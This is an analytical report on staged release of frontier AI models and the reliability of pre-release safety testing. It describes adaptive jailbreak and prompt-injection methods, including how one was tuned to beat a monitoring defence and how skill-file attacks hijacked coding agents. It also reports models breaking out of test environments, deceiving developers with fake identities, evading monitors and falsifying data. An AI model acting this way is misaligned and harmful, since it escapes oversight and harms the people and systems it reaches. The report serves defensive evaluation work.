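Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Fortune (2026) reported that this was partly because the company considered the model too good at getting around computer defences. About 50 partners got access through Project Glasswing, a programme for companies that defend or maintain important software. In early June, Anthropic said it was adding about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

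Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) recalled that Anthropic had said from the start that broader access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards. On 9 June, Anthropic decided its safeguards were sufficient and released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, with classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Claude Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners with the cyber safeguards lifted.

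Anthropic based the decision more on tests of the classifiers than on tests of the model. With the classifiers on, Fable made no progress on the company's tests of offensive hacking, but those tests did not include attempts to evade the classifiers. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses, produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic said that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, so it aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it could detect them before anyone used them at scale.

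Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about bioweapons. Then Mythos 5, without special training for the task, beat specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, and Anthropic was no longer certain that the narrow block was enough. It therefore sent most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, a rule it loosened in August.

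Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A rate that low disrupts the typical user very little, but it could still include a few users who are disrupted constantly. Suppose security and biology specialists account for 3% of sessions, and a classifier triggers in all of their sessions but only 1% of everyone else's. The overall rate would be just under 4%, and the specialists would hardly be able to use the model for their work.

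Something like this may have happened to Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals. He said in *Anthropic releases Mythos-class Fable 5 model with safeguards for cyber risks* (CSO Online, 2026) that Fable 5 had passed his routine defensive tasks, such as incident response and basic forensics, to Opus 4.8. One person's first tests can't establish how common this was, but his account is consistent with Anthropic's statement that it deliberately tuned its classifiers to be cautious.

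A fallback can also mislead users who don't know about it. A security team, for example, may trust an answer more when it thinks the strongest model wrote it. In its launch announcement, Anthropic promised to tell users about every fallback. Two days after the launch, though, Fortune reported that Anthropic was changing its approach after criticism for quietly downgrading certain requests.

At launch, Anthropic had no clear timeline for a trusted access programme with a regular application process. It now has two such programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for life sciences. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the models in the cybersecurity programme include Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 as well as the Mythos line. Vetting therefore now determines what a customer may do with several models, as well as which model the customer gets.

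Outside the blocked subjects, the public version, Fable 5.2, performs almost as well as Mythos 5.2. On a test of scientific research, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks in which the safeguards intervened. The gap would presumably be far larger for hacking, but Anthropic's table gives only the Mythos scores for its two cybersecurity tests.

### When the government withdrew a model

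On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own non-citizen staff, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and it disabled both models for the public. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reported that the government cited national security and a possible jailbreak of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and that Anthropic disputed this.

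The less restricted model, Mythos 5, became available again first, although the models' abilities alone would suggest the opposite order. The government approved it for a set of US organisations on 26 June, four days before lifting the controls on both models. Mythos 5 had a short list of known customers, so the government could approve them by name, whereas Fable 5 was open to anyone with an account.

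Fable 5 returned on 1 July with new safeguards. According to The Free Press Journal, Anthropic said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, had examined the old and new safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong". RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, noted that Fable 5 would now pass some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to Opus 4.8. Anthropic may therefore have accepted more false alarms to get the model back, although the timing alone doesn't show that the government required it to.

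*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. In both cases, the developer's own tests and thresholds were not enough to determine who could use its model.

### GPT-6 Astra after the Hugging Face incident

The Hugging Face incident, in which agents taking one of OpenAI's security tests broke into another organisation's network, delayed GPT-6 Astra even though Astra was not involved. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, while it improved the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. Certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra stayed on hold longer, and OpenAI restarted the main one on 28 August.

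OpenAI also built a test from the incident, giving models the hardest tasks from the original security exercise and placing tempting targets nearby to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that protect public products, tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI's case for releasing Astra included this result, which addressed the danger that a model breaks into systems on its own initiative.

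It did not address the risk that people might deliberately use Astra to break into systems. In the same weeks, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in computer security. OpenAI released the model on 3 September but limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers, and planned to extend it to vetted defenders through Daybreak Blue. It warned that Astra's safeguards would cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended, and might interrupt legitimate work that had little to do with security.

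OpenAI ended the delay when it judged that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. The restriction on advanced cyber work remains for anyone without approval, though OpenAI plans to approve more people. According to OpenAI, the incident caused the training pause. It is less clear how much the incident delayed the public release, because that depends on when OpenAI would otherwise have released the model.

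A worrying result doesn't always lead to restricted access. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling the reasoning it writes out, and that it could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. Both abilities make the model harder to supervise. OpenAI released Astra with monitoring of all tool use and said it would keep investigating. The cyber result affected access more, probably because OpenAI had set a threshold for it in advance and had a group of vetted users who could benefit from the blocked ability.

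### Thirteen days for cyber defenders

Google introduced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) described it as the company's strongest model and stressed its cybersecurity skills. At first, only a small group of cyber defenders could use it. *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026) reported that, with its guardrails off, Carbon had scored 88.2% on a test of finding real vulnerabilities and 54.8% on a test of exploiting them.

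Constantin also reported that no attack in Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark succeeded against Carbon, while 0.7% succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had released to paying users two weeks earlier. By that measure, Carbon was safer for its users. Its resistance to hijacking didn't speed up its public release, because Google was worried about what a malicious user could do with it.

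Google planned to extend access gradually through its Fairwind Program. KIberblick's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), a German article, describes the entry conditions. The programme accepts governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms, after a background check. Only their internal security teams may use the models. They must log their use, use a phishing-resistant sign-in method, and not share their access. Google said the programme had more than 650 partners. The company promised Carbon to developers, businesses and consumers "as soon as possible", but gave no date.

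The general release came on 10 November, announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). Consumers got access through AI Ultra, a subscription that starts at $100 a month in the United States, according to *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026). Paying developers and businesses also got access.

Defenders had Carbon to themselves for 13 days. The public had waited about two months for a Mythos-class model and about six for GPT-4V. The three waits had different purposes. Anthropic was waiting for safeguards it considered strong enough. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* argues that early access gives trusted defenders time to harden their systems. A head start like that can end when the time is up, without any new test result. Google may also have finished some safety work during those 13 days, so the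 short wait isn't evidence that it ignored the risk.

### Anthropic's pause on new releases

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued that AI companies should slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely. The essay lists steps Anthropic had already taken, including pausing the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require.

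The classifiers that justified Fable 5's release in June were no longer good enough for its successors, even though Anthropic had kept working on them. A filter that stops 99% of attempts may be adequate when the remaining 1% yield modest help, but not when they yield a working attack on a hardened network. More capable models need stronger safeguards, so a developer can keep improving its safeguards and still fall short of what its next model requires.

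The release pause has a condition for ending but no fixed length. CyberScoop's article applies the six weeks in its headline to the model's release, but *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) makes clear that the figure refers to a separate decision. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. Amodei said the delay was mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and improve alignment, and that no security incident had prompted it.

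Anthropic also delayed full internal use of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Staged release can therefore start with a company's employees. This makes sense for a model that might take unauthorised actions, because it could do so on the developer's systems before any customer uses it.

### What else decides the date

Some limits on access to a model look like safety measures but have other causes. Anthropic included Fable 5 in subscriptions at release, but only until 22 June, and planned to charge separately for it after that. It said that demand would be high and hard to predict, and that it would restore the model to subscriptions when it had enough capacity. The planned limit was due to a shortage of computers, not to anything testers had found.

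The form of a restriction is often a good clue to its cause. A company short of computing capacity has reason to limit how much people use a model, but little reason to answer a long question about tax law and refuse a short one about exploiting a browser. Safety concerns therefore explain blocks on particular subjects much better than a capacity shortage does. A delay to a whole model is harder to interpret because safety work, a chip shortage or a marketing plan can cause it.

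Competition can shorten a restriction. When Google announced Carbon, the model scored 59 on the Artificial Analysis index of model ability, one point ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. Google could have lost most of the commercial benefit of that lead if it had limited Carbon to defenders for a few more months. No public evidence shows that this determined the release date, but the incentive was clear. Amodei made a similar point about Anthropic's training delay, calling six weeks "very substantial" when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

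Announcing a pause might also help Anthropic hire people, even as the pause costs it revenue. Amodei wrote that many recruits had joined the company because of some responsible practice it was known for, and that other companies tended to copy the practice once candidates mentioned it. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) allows that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment, but adds that it sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see. The stated reason for the pause may still be true. The company had a specific finding about its classifiers, and pausing the release is a reasonable response to it.

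### Should defenders get the strongest models first?

Early access gives defenders a chance to find flaws before attackers do. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* argues that the same abilities can help people fix vulnerabilities or exploit them, so defenders should have an advantage before new threats arrive. If the maker of a widely used browser fixes a hundred flaws before the public gets the model, attackers who later use the model have a hundred fewer to find. Everyone who installs the update benefits, including people who could never have joined the programme.

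How much defenders benefit from early access depends on how quickly they can act. Suppose a software company finds 200 flaws on its first day with a new model and can fix ten a day. After 13 days it has fixed 130 and has 70 left. Its customers then have to install the fixes, and many will be slow to do so. Attackers can study a published fix to work out what was wrong. Axios reported that Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public. A short head start is therefore most useful to organisations that can both find flaws and update their systems quickly, and does little for those that criminals still hack using flaws from years ago.

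Defenders had more of a head start than the release dates suggest, because Fable 5's safeguards still blocked offensive hacking after it became public, while vetted defenders could use the full ability through Mythos 5. Defenders keep much of this advantage as long as the classifiers keep working and no comparable model is available without them. A good jailbreak could end the advantage for everyone at once, which is one reason companies that rely on this arrangement need strong tests of their classifiers.

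The most common complaint is about who gets access. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* objected that Mythos required approval and "a hefty wallet", and said the divide between haves and have-nots in cybersecurity had widened. Fairwind's selection criteria partly support this objection, since they favour national agencies, large platforms and operators of critical infrastructure. A volunteer who maintains a small program used by thousands of hospitals might protect more people than some of Fairwind's partners do, but has no security team to enrol.

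Mythos 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, and Mythos 5.2 costs 20% less than Mythos 5, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. But an agent that searches a large codebase for days can use many tokens, and Forrester expects total spending to rise as token prices fall.

Unequal access matters more for software that an organisation writes for itself than for shared software. A regional bank benefits when a Glasswing partner repairs its operating system, but nobody else is likely to look for flaws in the bank's own payment program. If the bank had asked Fable 5 to search for those flaws, its requests would have gone to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic later decided to let security teams apply for advanced cyber abilities on its cheaper models, which partly addresses the problem because a bank is more likely to be able to afford Sonnet 5.5 than Mythos.

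Even customers who pass vetting must, by default, let Anthropic keep all their traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days so that it can detect misuse spread over many requests. This is awkward for a company that has promised its clients that outsiders will store none of their data. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic lets eligible members of the cyber programme keep existing zero-retention agreements until a system is ready to monitor traffic within the customer's own infrastructure.

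The June order showed that even well-funded defenders can suddenly lose a model they depend on. Glasswing had just expanded to more than fifteen countries when the US government cut off access for every foreign national. A European hospital network that had reorganised its security work around Mythos 5 would have lost the model overnight, while attackers using other tools would have been unaffected.

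Giving defenders early access still looks better than giving everyone the full abilities on the same day, which would let attackers start looking for unfixed flaws at the same time as defenders. The argument is weaker for classifiers so broad that they block incident response, because they take an ability away from ordinary defenders without giving anyone a head start. Developers could answer much of the complaint about these restrictions by publishing how often vetted programmes reject applicants, how long decisions take, and how often classifiers block work later found to be legitimate.

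## How far can pre-release results be trusted?

Weaknesses found in pre-release tests are usually real. A test that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the testers may have used weak attacks or had a version of the model that customers never got. A low attack success rate is therefore more like a minimum than an estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve. Since 2025, developers have addressed some of these doubts, mainly by testing with stronger attackers.

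### Attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The defences' designers had mostly tested them on fixed sets of known attacks, or on automated attacks not tailored to the defence, and most had reported attack success rates near zero. The paper's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

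The researchers' attacks all follow the same loop. The attacker tries several wordings on the defended model, scores each one, and uses the best to write the next batch. In one version, a language model proposed the wordings and learned from the scores. In another, a search program kept the most promising wordings and had a language model vary them. The researchers also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work, and they checked the successful attacks by hand because an attack can fool an automatic grader too.

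One of the defences, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after any untrusted text to keep the model focused on it. Fixed attacks on this defence and a similar one succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful attack presented the malicious step as something the agent had to do before it could complete the user's request, so repeating the request didn't help. For MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of attacks, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Classifiers that screen the text did little better, and even the most resistant one failed 71% of the time.

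Knowing how a defence works helps an attacker. The defence MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action again. The search beat MELON 76% of the time without information about how it worked. When the attacker knew the method, it added a note telling any system that was only summarising to ignore the malicious instruction, and the success rate rose to 95%.

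Nasr and colleagues made the test demanding by giving their attackers plenty of computing power and, for the classifiers, a confidence score that a real attacker might not see. They deliberately didn't measure how much effort it took to beat each defence. A defence that takes thousands of tries to beat may still be worth having on a service that bans suspicious accounts, and the researchers accept that classifiers stop some unsophisticated attacks. They tested most defences one at a time, but report that combining several classifiers didn't stop their attacks.

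Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind co-wrote the paper, and OpenAI and Anthropic now use adaptive attackers in their own tests. The paper argues that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't protect a model against new ones, and that training works better when it keeps generating fresh attacks against the current model. OpenAI's GPT-Red does this. Even then, evidence from image recognition suggests that the protection covers only the kinds of attack used in training.

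Tests with fixed attacks can also rank models incorrectly by security. Zhang and colleagues, who tested the defence that turns text into pictures, first ran seven fixed attack templates on each model without that defence. The table compares those results with the worst-case rates from their adaptive tests.

| Model, reading outside content as text | Fixed attacks | Any attack found by adaptive attackers |
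|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 19.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2% | 83.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 50.8% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 90.0% | 100.0% |

On the fixed attacks, Haiku looked almost as safe as the two strongest models and about twenty times safer than GPT-5.4 mini. Against adaptive attackers, it did worse than GPT-5.4 mini. The columns aren't exactly comparable, because the fixed attacks covered four kinds of work, the adaptive ones covered only banking, and Haiku's 97.6% depended on an instruction not to ask for clarification. Still, a buyer who saw only the first column would not have known that Haiku was weak against adaptive attackers. The human red teaming cost about $20,000, which a large developer could easily afford for every release.

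Jailbreaks can also succeed more often when the attacker persists. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that the testing company Promptfoo's success rate in jailbreaking GPT-5.2 rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when its attacks could continue over several turns.

### Safe in a browser, hijacked while coding

A model that resists attacks in one product may fail in another. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) built eight imitation websites, including a bank, a shop and a staff portal, and planted instructions in their pop-ups, banners, hidden text and form labels. Saban wrote the attacks by hand, partly from descriptions in earlier papers. None succeeded in 140 multi-step attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Sonnet resisted even when it was instructed to follow any notices on the page.

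The true success rate can be above zero even when all 140 attempts fail. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all 140 fail is (1 − *p*)¹⁴⁰, which shrinks as *p* grows. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance becomes too small to accept. Saban used a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so the bound solves (1 − *p*)¹⁴⁰ = 0.025. The 140th root of 0.025 is about 0.974, so *p* is about 2.6%. The 2.3% bound for Opus 5's browser result allows the whole 5% at one end, which would give 2.1% here.

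The bound also depends on which attempts count. In two of the full set of 158 runs, an attack made the agent stop early. Both runs were on a task that involved checking a bank balance, and Saban excluded all runs on that task because the correct balance had changed during the experiment. Including them gives a success rate of 1.3% and an upper bound of about 4.5%. Saban's breakdown suggests that the 140 include four runs with no attack, but removing those raises the bound only to about 2.7%. A bigger problem is that many attempts reused the same few tasks, so they were not really independent.

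Saban also tested the same two models as coding agents. This time the attacks were in skill files, documents that tell an agent how to do a particular kind of job. The best attack hid a harmful script in a long checklist of routine steps.

| Model | Browser attacks | Best coding attack | Average of the coding attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 140 for both models together | 40 of 40 | 33.3% |
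| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 140 for both models together | 79 of 100 | 66.8% |

Saban tried three methods on Sonnet. One worked every time, so Sonnet's average implies that the other two never worked. A tester who tried only those two would have given Sonnet a perfect score.

Saban attributes this to developers training their models heavily against browser attacks, which many public tests use, and much less against malicious skill files. One objection is that an agent has more reason to obey a skill file, which is supposed to give it instructions, than a banner on a shopping site. Saban replies that in both cases a stranger wrote the text and the user meant no harm. The objection still weakens the claim about training, particularly because the two tests also measured success differently. Whatever the cause, the browser result would have misled a company that wanted to deploy a coding agent.

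The browser result applies more narrowly than it seems to. According to Saban, Anthropic reported in its Sonnet 4.6 system card that attacks succeeded in 1.29% of browser scenarios, down from 49.36% for Sonnet 4.5. In a later Anthropic test, described in VentureBeat's comparison of the spring's system cards, professional red teamers hijacked Sonnet 4.6 in 50.7% of attempts when it had no safeguards. The two tests used different attacks and perhaps different safeguards. Saban thinks that attacks written by optimisation software account for most of the high success rates in the research literature, but Anthropic's red teamers showed that skilled people can achieve high rates too.

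Saban warns readers not to cite the benchmark as evidence that these agents are safe in real use. The study also included a simple automated attacker, which failed in all 100 runs, but it had only five tries per case and cost about $10. Some agents may have resisted attacks partly because they were bad at their tasks. GPT-5.4 completed none of the ten email tasks in one round, and an agent that can't send a reply is also less likely to send one for an attacker.

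Attacks visible on the screen worked somewhat better. Saban reran 50 cases from VPI-Bench, the 2025 test with imitation shops and inboxes, on the two newer models. The models started to follow the attacker's instructions in one of the 30 cases that used a pop-up and in five of the 20 that used a message or email. In most of those five, they only opened the attacker's chosen site, where a login page stopped them.

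Older results are often impossible to recheck. Of six published studies that Saban audited, four never released the exact text of their best attacks and tested a model that its developer has since retired. Saban had planned to test one of those models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Anthropic withdrew it first.

### What four developers reported

In spring 2026, a buyer could not have compared the leading developers' resistance to prompt injection, because each had measured something different. VentureBeat set their documents side by side:

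| Developer and model | Where it tested | Attacks | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | Tool use, coding, computer use and browser | Adaptive, with up to 200 attempts | Success rates for each setting |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Connectors to outside services | Already known | A robustness score of 0.963 |
| Google, Gemini 3 | No published test | – | "Increased resistance", without a figure |
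| Meta, Llama | A public benchmark of 97 agent tasks | The benchmark's own | Success cut from 17.6% to 1.75% by added guardrails |

Meta's result measures the protective software it offers alongside its models, so it doesn't show how well a Llama model would resist attacks by itself. OpenAI's score of 0.963 is high but lower than the previous model's 0.998. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, failures rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, about eighteenfold. OpenAI did not present this as a decline, whereas Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.8 did worse than its predecessor at coding.

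VentureBeat argued that Anthropic's 31.5% browser rate, the highest figure that any of the four developers published, counted in Anthropic's favour. This is right about disclosure, because a buyer who picked the developer with the least alarming figure would have rewarded Google for publishing none. But neither the disclosure nor the table shows whether Anthropic's model was safer.

OpenAI has changed the most since then. By September it had replaced the connectors test with GPT-Red's attacks. For GPT-6 Astra, it also published Gray Swan's results for coding, tool use and computer use, with 1, 10 and 15 attempts. These results are much closer to Anthropic's reporting, but they combine the three settings into one rate and don't show how much the safeguards contributed. Google's Gemini 4 models now have published Gray Swan scores as well.

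These improvements make it harder to compare a developer's results over time. Anthropic stopped reporting direct prompt injection results in February 2026 because it considered indirect attacks the greater threat to businesses. VentureBeat found that reasoning sound but noted that the change made comparisons with earlier years harder. A developer could avoid most of this problem by running the old test alongside the new one for one more release.

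### The version that SecureBio tested

Developers keep changing a model until shortly before release, so an outside tester may examine something that customers never use. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra is the best-documented example:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio received access |
| 30 October | It gave OpenAI its preliminary findings |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplied updated launch candidates |
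| 13 November | SecureBio delivered its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI released the model |

SecureBio tested several versions of the model with different safeguards. With the system-level classifiers off, an early version refused 2.1% of requests in the exercise on evading DNA-order screening, while earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them in the same set-up. Sometimes the new model replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then continued to help. This reduced the immediate danger but could still teach a user methods that work on harmful sequences.

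After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request with the classifiers off. In the versions with full production safeguards, the classifiers had blocked every request throughout, so an ordinary customer would not have got this help even from the early version, as long as the classifiers worked. The missing refusals would have mattered if someone had got past the classifiers with a jailbreak, or if OpenAI had switched them off for a vetted user.

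The case is a good argument for outside testing, since SecureBio found a serious weakness within four days and OpenAI responded a week later. It also shows that a new model may not refuse as reliably as its predecessors, since the early version of this one fell far short of the earlier models' 100% refusal rate.

The 100% result after the fix is less conclusive. SecureBio measured it with the same exercise that had exposed the weakness, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI had restored refusals generally or mainly for this kind of request. SecureBio had a week with the updated versions before its final report was due. If SecureBio had found another problem on the last day, OpenAI would have had four days to fix it or postpone the release.

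Testers also have to trust the developer about which version they have. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* presents results for a version that was "stated to be the representative launch candidate". There is no reason to doubt this, but SecureBio had received several versions during its assessment, and an outsider can't easily tell from a model's answers whether it is the one that will be released.

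### Forecasts and what happened after release

In a January 2026 demonstration, Prompt Armor got Claude Cowork, Anthropic's office agent, to upload a user's files to an attacker's account. The demonstration is a useful check on what published success rates can predict.

According to VentureBeat, the Cowork attack came in a file disguised as a skill document and worked against both Claude Haiku and Claude Opus 4.5 without anyone approving the upload. Two months earlier, Anthropic had reported a 1.4% attack success rate for Opus 4.5 in its browser extension. The leak doesn't disprove that figure, because Cowork was a different product and the attack didn't come from a web page. In Saban's later coding tests, a model likewise resisted instructions on web pages but obeyed them in skill files.

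The leak also required both that the model obey the planted instruction and that the network restrictions let the files out. Prompt injection tests mostly measure whether the model obeys. VentureBeat overstated the connection when it called the leak the same vulnerability that Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Opus 4.6. A rate of successful hijackings on a graphical interface would not have shown that the list of approved addresses had a gap.

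Researchers had already found this flaw. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) reports that they first detected it in Anthropic's programming agent in October 2025, and that Prompt Armor said Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* also describes an isolation flaw that was known before Cowork existed. Apostol's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that, after the demonstration, Anthropic began updating Cowork's virtual machine to restrict access to files. A list of known, unfixed flaws would have been a better warning for Cowork's first users than a more precise success rate.

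We can't tell from one leak how often forecasts fail. Researchers chose to attack a prominent new product, and articles are rarely written about agents that get through their first week without trouble. Capability forecasts have done better in at least one case. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that benchmarks and expert assessments had already suggested models could carry out an attack like the one in July.

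OpenAI's simulation of its internal coding work comes closer to a real forecast. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had the model continue its staff's past coding tasks in a simulated workspace. The monitor raised 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, which implies a rate of about 0.06%, or between 0.04% and 0.09% allowing for chance. To check how realistic the simulation was, OpenAI asked another model to tell the real continuation from the simulated one. It picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

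OpenAI cautions that this method is more informative about its own offices than about customers, who use the model differently. OpenAI monitors Astra's public use, so it should be able to compare the rate of flags in real use with a simulated rate. Publishing that comparison would let outsiders measure directly how well the simulation predicts behaviour.

OpenAI also relies partly on monitoring to address doubts about pre-release tests, which it treats as one layer of protection among several. This is sensible because a monitor may catch an attack that no tester imagined. But monitoring helps less when a single failure does permanent damage. For example, if an agent sends a company's payroll records to a stranger, the developer can't undo that leak, even if it can prevent another.

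### What outside testers add

Outside testers are most useful when they ask a question the developer didn't. GPT-6 Astra never attacked the tempting targets in OpenAI's own test. AISI looked for a similar danger in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left open by accident.

In 60 of 499 runs of AISI's test, Astra went outside the exercise to attack other targets. For example, it wrote malicious code for an open-source project and created fake identities to deceive the project's developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in only 2 of 500 runs. OpenAI published these results in Astra's system card and noted that its own test, which found no such attacks, used only two planted services. Without AISI's test, readers could easily have concluded that Astra stays within its task even when the limits aren't spelled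 out.

Models can also recognise a test and behave differently in it, so both AISI and Apollo Research urged caution about what their results show.

Short access limits the kinds of tests that testers can devise more than the number they can run. Apollo had three days with GPT-6.2 Astra, and could read its chain of thought for two of them. It still ran one simulated research task 10,000 times and found that Astra falsified data in 17 runs. A test of 100 runs would have had about an 84% chance of missing this. But inventing a new kind of test takes longer than repeating one, so testers with only a few days will mostly use tests they already have. SecureBio reports that it had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, while its work on Astra took 18 days from first access to final report.

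The developer also decides what a tester may see. Apollo had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it had to compare GPT-6.2 Astra's reasoning with that of the older GPT-5.5. A tester that wants to be invited to examine the next model also has some reason to avoid embarrassing the developer. SecureBio publicised the 2.1% refusal rate in its report on Astra, which is evidence against the worst version of this worry.

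SecureBio tries to protect its independence by following published principles based on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it accepted OpenAI's suggestions on how to get the model's best performance but kept control of its methods, and it reviewed the work against the standard in its full report. Rules like these make a developer's influence easier to see, but they don't entitle the tester to more time or to a particular version of the model.

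Independence also depends on the software used for testing. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that evaluated it and to analyse the results, partly because of time pressure. VentureBeat quotes the company as acknowledging that a misaligned model "could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities". Anthropic didn't think this had been a significant risk. An outside tester can check such a judgement if it uses separate software and doesn't debug that software with the same model.

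Outside evaluators' results often become public after the model has been released. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) came out on 1 December, two weeks after the newer model and nearly three months after the older one. SecureBio published its account of GPT-6.2 Astra a day later, although OpenAI had received the final report before the launch. A business deciding in mid-November whether to adopt GPT-6.2 Astra could not have read either document.
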